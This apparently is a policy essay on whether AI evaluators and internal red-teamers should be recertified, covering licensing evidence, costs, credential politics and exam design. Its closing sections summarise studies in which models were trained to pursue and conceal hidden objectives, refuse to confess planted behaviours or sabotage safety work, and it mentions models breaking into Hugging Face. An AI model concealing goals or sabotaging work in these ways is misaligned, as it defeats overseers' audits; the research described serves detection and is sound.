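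ABIM could survive a revolt because many hospitals require its certificate. An AI certifier would have less power over its candidates because they could take jobs at developers instead.

### What licensing does to supply, prices and quality

Economists have studied licensing far more than recertification. A licence makes an occupation more expensive to enter, so fewer people enter it and those who do can charge more. But the required training may make them better at the job, and customers who can't judge quality themselves benefit from knowing that everyone has met a minimum standard. Whether the public is better off overall depends on the occupation.

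In *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, Kleiner and Soltas (2022) studied occupations that some states license and others do not, such as electricians and dental assistants. They found that licensing an occupation raised wages by 15% and reduced employment by 29%. Customers valued the licensed work more, which offset about 80% of the rise in prices. Overall, licensing reduced the occupation's value to workers and customers by about 12%. Workers bore most of this loss, because higher pay made up for only about 60% of what it cost them to qualify.

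This estimate doesn't transfer directly to AI auditors. Kleiner and Soltas warn that it is a poor guide to the effects of licensing doctors and lawyers, whom every state licenses, and their extrapolation suggests that licensing does more good than harm in such occupations. Their calculation also leaves out harm to third parties, such as passers-by near a badly run building site. Protecting third parties is a main reason for auditing frontier AI, since the victims of a cyberattack or an engineered disease may not be customers of the developer or its auditor.

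The best evidence that licensing can save lives comes from midwifery laws that US states and cities introduced between 1900 and 1940. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) compared places that adopted these laws at different times and found that requiring a licence reduced deaths among mothers by 7–8%. But the study tested initial licensing, not recertification, and AI evaluation has fewer practices with known effects than midwifery, where some were known to kill or save patients.

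*Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2024) found no such benefit in home improvement. On a large online platform, stricter licensing rules were associated with less competition and higher prices, but customers were no more satisfied. They also paid more attention to a professional's reviews than to whether the platform had verified a licence. But customer reviews are a poor substitute for a credential in AI auditing, because a client may never learn that an audit missed something, whereas a homeowner can usually tell whether a tap still leaks.

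The closest parallel is the 150-hour education rule for US accountants. Barrios found that the rule reduced the number of first-time exam candidates by 15%, and found no gain in quality. The profession lost strong candidates, who would have passed all four parts in one sitting, as well as weak ones, who would have failed all four. Barrios suggests that able people give up more by spending an extra year on education because they have better alternatives. The same is probably true of AI evaluators, whose skills developers also want.

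Removing the rule seems to bring people back. When the requirement falls from 150 hours to 120, about 25% more people attempt the exam for the first time and pass rates do not change, according to the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Reducing a Barrier to Entry*. Sutherland (2023), in *Occupational Licensing and Minority Participation in Professional Labor*, found that the rule reduced entry 13% more among minority candidates than among others, and traced the gap to family income and access to financial aid.

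All these studies are about entering an occupation. Kleiner and Soltas observe that people already in an occupation often support licensing because the laws tend to exempt them and make newcomers pay. Recertification, by contrast, puts the cost on established practitioners every few years. They therefore have less reason to use it to keep out competitors and more reason to weaken it or leave, which is consistent with the doctors' revolt.

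### How many people can evaluate a frontier model?

Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of frontier AI evaluators and auditors, but the field is clearly small. METR, one of its best-known organisations, has only 35 staff. Its founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that she wants to make the team several times larger and can raise the money, but can't find the people, even with salaries of up to $503,000. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese news report on the shortage, is based on that interview.

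The shortage is worst among experienced people. MATS Research, which trains AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It concluded that organisations turn away promising applicants because they lack senior researchers to supervise them. A recertification scheme would need the same senior people to write and mark its tests as well as take them.

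Demand for auditors may soon grow much faster than supply. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) describes a Massachusetts bill that would require an annual compliance audit of AI companies and independent evaluations of catastrophic risk about every four months, so each company covered would need at least four outside reviews a year. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Irwin that "the AI universe is a very small one." But Nat Purser of AVERI, a non-profit that designs standards for AI audits, thought a concerted effort could overcome the problem.

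A shortage of good evaluators is a reason not to take up their time, but it is also a reason to check competence. When laws require companies to buy audits and there are too few good auditors, less able ones will fill the gap. Brundage and colleagues list growing the pool of auditors quickly "without compromising quality" among the most urgent challenges. But that concern is mostly about newcomers, so an entry test would address it more directly than requiring METR's most experienced staff to retake an exam.

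### An illustrative bill

The cost of recertifying AI evaluators depends on how many there are, how many hours each would spend on it, and what their time is worth. Nobody knows these numbers. As an illustration, if 300 evaluators each spent 60 hours a year preparing for and taking tests, and their time was worth $200 an hour, recertification would take 18,000 hours a year, worth $3.6 million. That is the work of ten full-time people, each working 1,800 hours a year.

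The hourly rate is plausible. METR's *Member of Technical Staff* advertisement offers $286,000 to $503,000 a year, or about $160 to $280 an hour before benefits. The 60 hours are more of a guess and are over three times the 17 hours a year estimated for doctors. The table shows how the cost changes with the assumptions.

| Assumed scheme | Hours a year | Value of the time | Full-time people |
|---|---|---|---|
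| 300 evaluators, 60 hours each, $200 an hour | 18,000 | $3.6 million | 10 |
| The same, but 17 hours each, as for doctors | 5,100 | $1.0 million | 3 |
| The same as the first, but $280 an hour | 18,000 | $5.0 million | 10 |
| 1,000 evaluators, 60 hours each, $200 an hour | 60,000 | $12.0 million | 33 |

Money is not a serious obstacle. If the six companies that signed the White House accord split the $3.6 million, each would pay $600,000 a year, not much more than METR's top salary. But the same money could do a lot of good elsewhere. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder cybersecurity benchmark based on serious, unpublished software flaws (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so $3.6 million would buy 36 to 72 of them.

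The lost time matters more. Sixty hours is about 3.3% of an evaluator's working year, so the scheme would make up for this if it made the remaining work about 3.4% more valuable. That doesn't seem impossible, especially since evaluators would have spent some of those hours studying anyway.

But if one evaluator in 20 left the field rather than take the test, the scheme would lose another 15 full-time people, more than all the hours of preparation. The remaining work would then have to become about 9% more valuable. Whether good people leave therefore matters more than how long the test takes, so a trial of recertification should record who drops out and why.

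The timing of the exam matters too. Some testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. If their exams fell on those days, the evaluation could lose a large part of its team, even though the exams take up little of the year. A certifier could avoid this cheaply by letting candidates choose their dates.

The example leaves out the cost of making the test. If writing, updating and marking it cost $2 million a year, ABIM could spread that over more than 250,000 doctors at $8 each, but 300 evaluators would have to pay almost $6,700 each. A frontier AI exam also needs new material more often than a medical one, so a cheap exam would probably be out of date.

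### When a certificate replaces judgement

Credentialism means treating a credential as proof of ability, or requiring one, when it doesn't show enough about a person's work to justify that. It often begins with the choice of exam questions. Examiners need answers they can mark consistently, so they tend to ask about the clauses of a standard or the steps of a known method. Candidates then study those and may neglect the harder skill of noticing when a surprising result doesn't make sense.

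People who rely on evaluators may also stop judging evaluators' competence for themselves. Without a certificate, a careful client has to read an evaluator's past reports, ask who will do the work, and check whether they have done anything similar. A certificate gives the client an excuse to skip these checks. If the audit turns out to be wrong, the client can avoid blame by pointing out that the auditor was fully qualified, even if the certificate didn't protect the public.

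If the law requires only that an auditor be certified, a developer could choose the one who does the least work. Suppose two auditors hold the same certificate, and one quotes $400,000 for ten weeks' work while the other quotes $80,000 for two. Hiring either would satisfy the law, so the more careful auditor would have to work faster or lose the contract. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. Those terms would have to cover the amount of work as well as the auditor's independence.

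Certifiers may compete in the same way. Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024), in *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom*, warn that sellers of AI audit credentials could lower their standards to offer cheaper and quicker training. Sellers could do this in the market for ISO 42001 Lead Auditor certificates, where prices already range from $150 to $1,500 and a candidate who only needs the title has little reason to choose a demanding course.

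Faveri and colleagues propose that governments set minimum requirements for training and credentials, which certifiers could exceed. This would deal well with the worst cases. Under the White House accord, a developer can hire anyone, so even a modest minimum would be an improvement. But a minimum gives developers no reason to prefer an excellent auditor to a barely adequate one.

Clients and the public need a way to compare auditors who all meet the minimum. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers fund independent analysis of the quality of audits and auditors, and publish the results. Expert reviews of finished audits would be much more informative than customer ratings on a home improvement site, and would make it harder for weak auditors to rely on a certificate alone.

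### Who drops out and who profits

Recertification would be a light burden for a full-time evaluator at a large organisation but a heavy one for somebody who does this work occasionally. Under the assumptions above, a virologist who spends 100 hours a year helping to test whether models could assist a bioweapons programme would need another 60 to keep her certificate. She would probably stop doing evaluations, and the team would lose the one person who can tell whether a model's instructions would work.

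Security specialists who test models between other jobs would face the same choice, as would academics and independent researchers, who often have no employer to pay for the exam or their time. Some of these people depend less on AI companies for income than professional evaluators do. A rule meant to make evaluations more trustworthy could therefore shift the work towards people with stronger financial ties to developers.

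A certifier can reduce this problem by accepting other proof of competence. The virologist could show her recent laboratory work and take only a short test on how to question a model, and a penetration tester could submit the result of a recent practical security exam. Such proof should replace only the parts of recertification that cover the same skills. California's special treatment of licensed accountants is too generous by this standard.

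Subsidies would also help. Faveri and colleagues suggest public funding for training AI auditors and grants for organisations that develop courses. But fees made up only about a tenth of doctors' recertification costs, and if the same is true for AI evaluators, waiving the exam fee would not be enough. To include independent researchers, a funder would have to pay for their time. Paying 100 people for 60 hours each at $200 an hour would cost $1.2 million a year. This is affordable, though the funder should not be one of the companies the researchers evaluate.

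Large accountancy firms would probably gain. They already have training departments, can spread the cost over many clients and can replace someone who is away for an exam, whereas a two-person testing company would lose half its staff that day. Certifiers would gain even more directly, since renewal turns a single sale into regular income. Sandhu and colleagues estimated that internists would pay the American Board of Internal Medicine $561 million in fees over ten years.

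Desai, Schellman's chief executive, argues for minimum qualifications by citing the decades her profession has spent developing standards for competence, independence and quality. Those standards mostly concern financial accounts, cybersecurity and privacy, and they don't show that an experienced assurance firm can draw out a model's hidden abilities.

Desai's firm, Schellman, has a commercial interest in stricter entry rules, but some of her proposals, such as disclosing commercial relationships, would bind Schellman as much as its rivals. Legislators should want evidence on minimum qualifications and accreditation from someone who doesn't sell accredited assurance. Desai also worries that expensive assurance would exclude smaller AI developers, and the same reasoning applies to smaller assessors.

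### Who controls the credential?

Whoever writes the test also decides, to some extent, whose view of AI risk counts as expertise. A dispute in Washington shows why this could matter. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported in September that companies and officials were competing over who would become the trusted outside evaluators. Critics had singled out people at METR for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose members often see AI as a possible cause of catastrophe.

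Critics also objected to links with AI companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety expert who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also left to work at METR. METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials said that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that former employees of developers are well suited to evaluating models.

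These objections are about whether someone's beliefs bias their work and whether a personal connection is too close. A competence test can't answer either question, and the second belongs in conflict-of-interest rules. But people who wanted to exclude or protect METR could use the test to do so. Examiners who worry mainly about AI escaping human control might ask questions that a defence contractor's staff would fail. If examiners regard that worry as ideology, they might test only the ability to find software flaws, which would give METR no credit for its particular expertise.

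Neither exam would be obviously political. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, told Curi that many evaluations fail to measure how often models create software vulnerabilities or how much their answers vary. Both are sensible things to measure, but his company also evaluates AI systems for clients, so he has a commercial reason to want them in the standard. Almost anyone qualified to write the exam will have a similar financial or reputational stake.

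Periodic renewal gives more power to whoever controls the credential. A hostile certifier can only refuse new applicants if certificates last for life, but if they expire every two years, it can also remove a critic at the next renewal or change the syllabus after an election. A former METR researcher told Axios that evaluators already have to stay on good terms with developers to get access to unreleased models. With recertification, they would have to stay on good terms with the certifier too.

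A certifier can limit this danger by publishing the syllabus in advance, hiding candidates' names from markers and allowing appeals to an outside panel. Several competing certifiers would prevent any one from excluding a whole school of thought, but could also start the race to the bottom that Faveri and colleagues describe. A public minimum standard with several certifiers above it is probably the best compromise. The minimum would still be decided politically, so it should cover only matters on which the rival camps agree, such as checking that a test network is sealed.

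### Would a voluntary scheme avoid these costs?

If recertification is voluntary, independent researchers can keep working without taking the exam. Strong evaluators can ignore a bad exam, which pressures the certifier to improve it. Clients can still use a voluntary certificate as a signal of competence. These are good reasons to start with a voluntary scheme in a young field with no proven exam.

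Board certification for American doctors is legally voluntary, but according to *Medical specialty certification in the United States*, many came to feel that they were memorising trivia to keep their hospital jobs. The same could happen to AI evaluators without any new law. An insurer might offer better terms to developers with certified auditors, a government department might ask for certified auditors in its contracts, and within a few years an evaluator without the certificate might find no work.

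A regulator can't fully prevent this, but public buyers could accept other evidence of competence, such as a record of good evaluations that independent experts have reviewed. They could also allow uncertified specialists to work under a certified lead, so a team could still bring in the virologist for her 100 hours.

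## Should red-teamers inside AI companies face the same rule as outside auditors?

A certificate is most useful to people who have to rely on a stranger's judgement, such as readers of an outside auditor's report. An internal red-teamer reports mainly to an employer, who can read the test transcripts, have two people test the same model and compare their findings, or reassign anyone who keeps missing problems. After a year, the employer should know more about a tester's competence than any exam could show.

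The employer also has its own reasons to hire competent red-teamers. A developer that releases a model with weak safeguards risks lawsuits, lost customers and the humiliation of having to withdraw it. For similar reasons, most US states let engineers who work for manufacturers practise without a licence.

### Why insiders might need a rule anyway

Internal teams test a model first, and outsiders often build on their results. The Frontier Model Forum says that when outside assessors repeat a company's tests, they usually choose results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. A careless internal test that produces a score well below the threshold is therefore among the least likely to be repeated. Assessors who only review the company's methods can't catch mistakes in how its staff carried them out.

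Suppose a company treats a 50% success rate on a set of hacking tasks as dangerous. Its red-teamer uses poor tools and reports 5%, though a better tester would have reached 45%. An outside reviewer has time to rerun only three of the company's 20 tests and picks the three with results closest to their thresholds. This test isn't among them, so the reviewer's report repeats the red-teamer's mistake.

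An employer may not notice that a red-teamer lacks skill, and a manager with a launch date may be happy with any report that lists no problems. A minimum standard for insiders would at least stop a company from staffing its red team with people who are unlikely to find problems.

But some companies ignore good testers. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter to OpenAI from 20 House Democrats. According to the letter, which cites The New York Times, two employees warned executives that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing, months before its models broke into Hugging Face. The executives answered that testing needed to be quick to keep the releases on schedule. If that is accurate, the employees were competent enough to see the problem, and retesting them would not have helped.

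### Why most American engineers have no licence

The great majority of practising engineers in the United States are unlicensed, according to the trade magazine Design World. Engineers who offer their services to the public generally need a licence, but an "industrial exemption" in state laws covers many who work on their employer's products. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), which represents licensed engineers, counts 53 states and territories with some form of exemption, including 16 that exempt public utilities.

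The American Society of Mechanical Engineers defends the exemption in *Industrial Exemption* (2014), but only for companies that are properly insured and have procedures to ensure they follow laws, standards and best practice. It argues that such companies have enough at stake in the safety of their products to protect the public. It also encourages its members to get licensed voluntarily, though NSPE reports that the vast majority of engineers in industry get no such encouragement from their employers.

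Critics doubt that a company's own interests are enough. The president of Pennsylvania's engineering society complained that the state had no minimum standards of competence for engineers who design and maintain industrial sites (reported in NSPE, 2014). Stuart Walesh, an engineer who campaigns against the exemption, argued in *Machine Design* that exempt employers tend to develop "bottom line-first cultures." NSPE's *Licensure Exemptions* proposes requiring a licence only for engineers "in responsible charge" of work that could affect public safety. NSPE's members would benefit from that rule because it would increase demand for licensed engineers.

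The critics' best case came from Massachusetts, where high-pressure gas entered a low-pressure network in the Merrimack Valley on 13 September 2018. The explosions and fires killed one person and damaged 131 structures, including at least five homes that were destroyed, according to *Natural Gas Distribution System Project Development and Review (Urgent)* (2018), a report by the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator. Crews had taken an old iron main out of use without moving its pressure sensors to the new plastic main. As the pressure in the disused pipe fell, the pressure regulators let more gas into the network.

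The gas company's own review of the plans had missed the omission. The NTSB recommended that 31 states end their exemptions and require a licensed engineer to approve every future gas project. According to NSPE, the NTSB found that an engineer's stamp would show that someone with the "requisite skills, knowledge, and experience" had approved the plans. Massachusetts adopted the requirement only after the disaster.

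It is less clear that a licence would have prevented the explosions. ENR, a construction industry magazine, reports that the gas company's owner warned its subsidiaries in 2015 that this kind of sensor problem could be catastrophic. So somebody in the organisation had the relevant knowledge, and a licensed engineer who never received the warning might have missed the sensors too. APGA (2019), a trade association for publicly owned gas utilities, accepted that reviewers need the right knowledge and skills but objected to treating a licence as the only proof of them. NSPE itself concedes that licensing can't prevent every accident.

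The case for the exemption is weaker for frontier AI than for most manufactured goods. A company that makes faulty pumps can usually insure itself against the damage. If a model helped someone start an epidemic, the losses could far exceed what its developer or any insurer could pay. By ASME's own reasoning, the developer would then have too little at stake to justify the exemption. For ordinary failures, such as a chatbot that gives customers wrong prices, the exemption makes good sense.

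Licensed engineers generally renew without resitting their exam, by paying a fee and, in most states, completing continuing education. So the dispute over the exemption is about whether insiders should have to qualify at all, and it isn't evidence for testing them again.

### What internal auditors' credentials change

Internal auditors are a closer match for red-teamers, because their job is to look for problems inside their own company, such as financial controls that don't work or that staff don't follow. Their international body, the Institute of Internal Auditors, offers a voluntary credential called Certified Internal Auditor. Candidates must pass a three-part exam, show relevant experience and agree to follow a code of ethics that covers integrity, objectivity, confidentiality and competence. Practising holders must complete 40 hours of continuing education a year but don't retake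 the exam.

No study seems to have isolated the effect of the certificate itself. *Does Internal Audit Function Quality Deter Management Misconduct?* (Ege, 2015) found less misconduct by managers at companies with more competent internal audit departments. Its measure of competence combined certificates with experience and training, so the certificates may have contributed little. Honest managers may also be more willing to pay for a good audit department, which would be another selection effect.

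*Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality* (Abbott, Daugherty and colleagues, 2016) found that internal auditors improved a company's financial reporting only when they were both competent and independent. That fits the reported experience of the OpenAI employees who understood a problem but could not get executives to fix it.

Internal auditors often face pressure to soften their findings. Miller and Rittenberg (2015) surveyed heads of internal audit in North America for *The Politics of Internal Auditing*, and more than half said that someone had told them at least once to leave out or change an important finding. Their profession has a long-established code of ethics, which may have helped some of them refuse but didn't stop managers from asking.

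Internal audit standards also call for an outside assessment of each internal audit department at least every five years. Assessors can look at whom the department reports to and what happened to its findings, which an exam for its staff would not cover.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Supporters of professional credentials sometimes argue that credentials protect employees who report bad news. An engineer who refuses to approve an unsafe design can tell her manager that signing would put her licence at risk, and a certified red-teamer could say much the same about a misleading safety report. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, is a useful test of this argument.

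The three did more than red-teaming. Balesni worked on evaluations of whether models behave as intended. Wang helped lead work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Korbak was METR's technical contact for its investigation of the Hugging Face incident. All three were insiders who had to judge whether their employer's models were safe.

OpenAI wrote on 9 October 2026 that it had parted ways with the three safety researchers the week before, after an investigation found that "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). The company said that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work requires a high degree of trust, but it gave few details (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute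 over AI risks*, 2026). The House Democrats' letter adds that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, an outside AI safety group.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny that they shared confidential information outside the company. Their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, says that they followed the company's norms at the time, and that policies for the Hugging Face investigation "were being developed in real time." Korbak has said that OpenAI told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang had been given access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says she asked IT to remove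 her access, that IT failed to do so, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes.

The two accounts conflict on whether the rules were clear and whether anyone broke them, and the public evidence doesn't settle who is right. But neither account suggests that the researchers were bad at their jobs, so periodic retesting would have been irrelevant.

A credential with a professional code might also have helped by specifying what an employee may tell an outside investigator invited by the company, and whether to keep records of those conversations. Both sides would then have had a written standard that predated the dispute. The certifier could have heard the evidence and published its own finding, which would have helped the researchers if they were right.

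It could equally have helped OpenAI. Professional codes usually include a duty of confidentiality, and a certifier might treat disappearing messages as a failure to keep proper records. The three could then have lost their certificates as well as their jobs. A certifier also could not have made OpenAI hand over its evidence or rehire them unless the law or a contract gave it that power.

### When a professional code counts in court

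American employers can generally dismiss people without giving a reason, but many states make an exception when a dismissal violates public policy. In 1996 Colorado's supreme court ruled that Diana Mariani, an accountant who said she had lost her job for objecting to misleading accounts, could base her wrongful-dismissal claim on the ethics rules of the state's accountancy board. In 1980 New Jersey's supreme court accepted that a professional code might sometimes support such a claim. But it ruled against Grace Pierce, a doctor who had opposed her employer's plan to test a drug containing saccharin, because her profession's ethics gave no clear instruction on the medical judgement in dispute.

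Most disagreements about frontier models would probably be more like Pierce's. Experts can disagree in good faith about whether a model is safe enough to release, and a code that told red-teamers to "protect the public" would not settle the question. A private certifier's code would also carry less weight than a state board's rules. An employee would have a stronger case under a clear prohibition, such as a ban on reporting tests that nobody ran.

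Whistleblower laws offer more direct protection, though with gaps. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that ordinary laws protect people who report lawbreaking, while many of the AI risks that worry employees aren't illegal. Retaliation is also hard to prove. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, which backed down after the press reported the demand.

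Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments to SB 53, California's 2025 AI safety law, narrowed the group of employees it protects. The law still covers those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which should include many internal red-teamers. It protects them when they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53 to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but not when they report to an outside evaluator such as METR. Extending the protection to reports made to evaluators the company has formally engaged would help someone in Korbak's position more than a certificate would.

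### Three possible rules

| Rule | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Certify every internal red-teamer | Sets a minimum for everyone who produces evidence | Costs the most time and excludes occasional specialists |
| Require one certified person to sign each safety report | Makes a named, competent person answerable | The company may choose someone compliant |
| Have no personal rule for insiders | Leaves hiring to the people who see the work | Depends on outsiders to catch weak tests |

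Certifying everyone would take a lot of staff time. If a company had 100 internal testers and each spent 60 hours a year on recertification, it would lose 6,000 hours a year, the work of more than three full-time people. The rule would also be easy to avoid. Many employees test models for part of the week and do research for the rest, so a company could call them researchers and leave only a few red-teamers to certify. A company that obeyed the rule in good faith might stop asking its chemists or security engineers to help for a day, because they would need certification first.

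Exempting internal red-teamers from individual recertification works well if outsiders can check their evidence thoroughly. Outsiders would need to rerun the tests that gave worrying results and some of those that gave reassuring ones, preferably chosen at random. Few outside evaluators have that much time or access today. Until they do, the public depends heavily on internal tests by people whose competence nobody outside the company has checked.

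The single signatory is the best compromise. It resembles the NTSB's rule for gas projects and an EU law that requires medicine makers to have a "qualified person," often an employee, certify each batch before it goes on sale. For a frontier model, the signatory would confirm which tests the staff ran, what they left out, whether the conclusion follows from the results and whether anyone on the team disagrees. If the signatory and two deputies each spent the same 60 hours, the company would need 180 hours a year instead of 6,000.

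No signatory will know every field, so the report should name the specialists whose judgement it relies on. The certificate would need to test the ability to question specialists and spot weak inferences more than the ability to run every attack. METR's criticism of Anthropic's employee survey is a good example of this skill.

A developer could defeat the rule by choosing a signatory who never objects or by dismissing one who does. US public companies must disclose when they change their outside auditor and report certain disagreements with the old one. A developer that replaces its signatory could likewise have to disclose the change and give a regulator its reasons. The signatory would also need to be able to raise concerns directly with independent board members. Without these protections, the rule might mainly help executives shift blame to the signatory.

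An internal red-teamer who signs a report for a regulator or the public should face the same recertification rule as an outside lead auditor, because readers rely on both signatures in the same way. Other internal red-teamers don't need individual recertification. The companies in the White House accord could try this without waiting for a law. Stan reports that each has promised to form an internal safety team, and each could name one member to sign the team's reports.

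## How would a recertification scheme for AI evaluators work, and how could it be tested?

A certifier could check evaluators' competence in at least five ways. They differ in cost, in how closely they resemble the job and in how people could game them.

| Design | What it measures | Main cost | How people could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written exam | Knowledge of methods, statistics and rules | Study time | Memorising leaked questions or asking an AI model |
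| Frequent short questions | Whether people follow new developments | A steady supply of new questions | Looking up answers without learning them |
| Practical assessment | Whether a person can find known flaws | Building flawed models, and a day or two per candidate | Sharing the flaws, or learning the examiner's habits |
| Proficiency testing of teams | What a team reports on a case with a known answer | Several people's time per case | Giving the case to the best staff, or comparing notes with another team |
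| Inspection of finished audits | The quality of real work | Expert inspectors and access to records | Tidying files, or working only on what inspectors check |

Short questions are the least expensive way to tell evaluators about new developments, and a written exam can cover lasting knowledge such as statistics. Neither shows whether someone can find a fault in a model. Inspection has the strongest evidence, which comes from audits of US public companies, but it can't show how a team would handle an unfamiliar problem. If a renewed certificate is to be evidence of current ability, renewal should depend mainly on a practical assessment. Team tests and inspections can then show how people work outside exams.

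### How many people would the test misjudge?

Suppose, as before, that a test catches 80% of weak evaluators and wrongly fails 10% of competent ones, but that there are now 300 evaluators, 30 of them weak. The test then fails 24 weak evaluators and 27 competent ones, and the other six weak evaluators pass.

These numbers depend heavily on the retake rule. The table assumes that every attempt is as accurate as the first, that a person's results are independent, and that nobody learns anything between attempts.

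| Rule | Weak evaluators who lose the certificate | Competent evaluators who lose it | Weak evaluators who keep it | Tests taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test, no retake | 24 | 27 | 6 | 300 |
| One retake for anyone who fails | 19 | 3 | 11 | 351 |
| Up to four retakes | 10 | 0 | 20 | 401 |
| Two tests, and a pass required in both | 29 | 51 | 1 | 549 |
| Two failures out of three tests | 27 | 8 | 3 | 658 |

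Allowing one retake lets 24 of the 27 competent evaluators who failed pass, but it also passes five more weak ones. With four retakes, two-thirds of the weak evaluators eventually pass by luck. Removing the certificate after two failures out of three tests fails fewer competent evaluators and passes fewer weak ones than a single test does, but it requires more than twice as many tests.

US medical laboratories already work under a rule like the last one. They regularly test samples whose contents the organiser knows and report the results. Under federal regulations (eCFR), a score below 80% in a round is typically unsatisfactory, and failing two rounds in a row, or two out of three, counts as unsuccessful performance.

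Assuming that attempts are independent makes every rule that allows a second attempt look better than it is. If a biosecurity specialist fails because half the questions are about hacking, she will probably fail again. Suppose half of the 27 competent people who failed did so for a lasting reason like this. About 15 would then fail the retake, instead of the three expected if attempts were independent.

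Assuming that nobody learns between attempts is too pessimistic, because failing people is partly meant to make them relearn. A certifier could require supervised work before a retake, so that a pass is more likely to come from improvement than from luck.

The results also depend on how many weak evaluators there are. If only three of the 300 were below standard, the single test would catch two of them and wrongly fail about 30 competent ones. Before revoking any certificates, a certifier should therefore estimate how common incompetence is, perhaps by giving the test to volunteers with no consequences for failing.

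### What a practical assessment could look like

The examiner could hide flaws in an evaluation and count how many each candidate finds. A two-day exam could begin with a practice network and a set of hacking tasks that a model is about to attempt. The examiner would have planted five flaws, including an open internet connection, a task with no solution and a grading program that rejects a correct answer.

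Candidates would then receive six small models, four of which have a hidden behaviour, such as praising any work by employees of one company. On the second day, candidates would review a fictional developer's safety report in which four conclusions don't follow from the evidence.

Including clean models prevents candidates from scoring well by calling every model suspicious. Candidates should also give a probability that each model is flawed. An examiner can grade these answers with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, counting a flawed model as 1 and a clean one as 0. Lower scores are better. An answer of 90% scores 0.01 if the model is flawed and 0.81 if it is clean, while always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

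Candidates have to look for 13 flaws because a shorter test would be too unreliable. Suppose competent evaluators find any given flaw 60% of the time and weak ones 30%. If the test had one flaw and candidates had to find it to pass, 70% of weak candidates would fail, but so would 40% of competent ones. With 13 flaws and a pass mark of six, 83% of weak candidates and 10% of competent ones would fail, close to the rates in the earlier example. With 20 flaws and a pass mark of nine, the figures would be 89% and 6%.

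If each of the 300 evaluators spent 16 hours on the assessment and examiners spent eight hours marking each submission, a round would take 7,200 hours. At $200 an hour, that is $1.4 million, not counting preparation time or the cost of building the flawed models.

### What researchers found when they planted flaws

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known exercise of this kind. Researchers trained a model to seek high ratings from the software that scores answers during training, including by exploiting quirks in the software's scoring. They also trained the model to conceal this objective. Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective.

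*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams auditing a model found its hidden objective. The fourth team could only send the model questions, while the others could also study its internal workings and training data. The fourth team's failure may therefore reflect its access more than its skill. A recertification exam would have to give every candidate the same access, or the scores would reflect differences in access as well as skill.

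People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but AI agents can start afresh as often as researchers like. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the same hidden-objective problem to an AI agent, which solved it in 13% of attempts. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. The researchers had used this problem while developing the agent, so the agent might do worse on a new one.

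Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models to compare auditing tools on more than one case. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours and was trained not to confess to it. An agent included the right behaviour in its ten guesses 35.5% of the time when it could only chat with the models, and 58% of the time when it also had the best extra tool.

The agent's success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had planted a behaviour. Averaged across tools, it was 51.3% for the easiest kind of training and 22.2% for the hardest, although the list of behaviours was the same. Two candidates asked to find the same bias could therefore face exams of very different difficulty.

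In January 2026, Anthropic tested its auditing process on five models, three of which it had trained to sabotage the company's work. One researcher, who does the same job in real audits, had two hours and the output of an AI auditing agent. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, report that he classified all five correctly. The agent's summaries and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. He caught the other two by reading individual transcripts that the agent had marked as concerning, because averaging had obscured the evidence in them.

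This is a good model for an exam question because it tests whether a person adds anything to what the software can do alone. But it involved only one auditor, and nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide.

People did much worse against a human saboteur who was trying to avoid detection. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), one researcher carried out ten AI safety experiments honestly, then repeated nine of them, some twice, while secretly steering them to a wrong conclusion. Twenty-five auditors audited the records 104 times in total. For each audit, they had 90 minutes of working time and could use AI assistants and run their own experiments.

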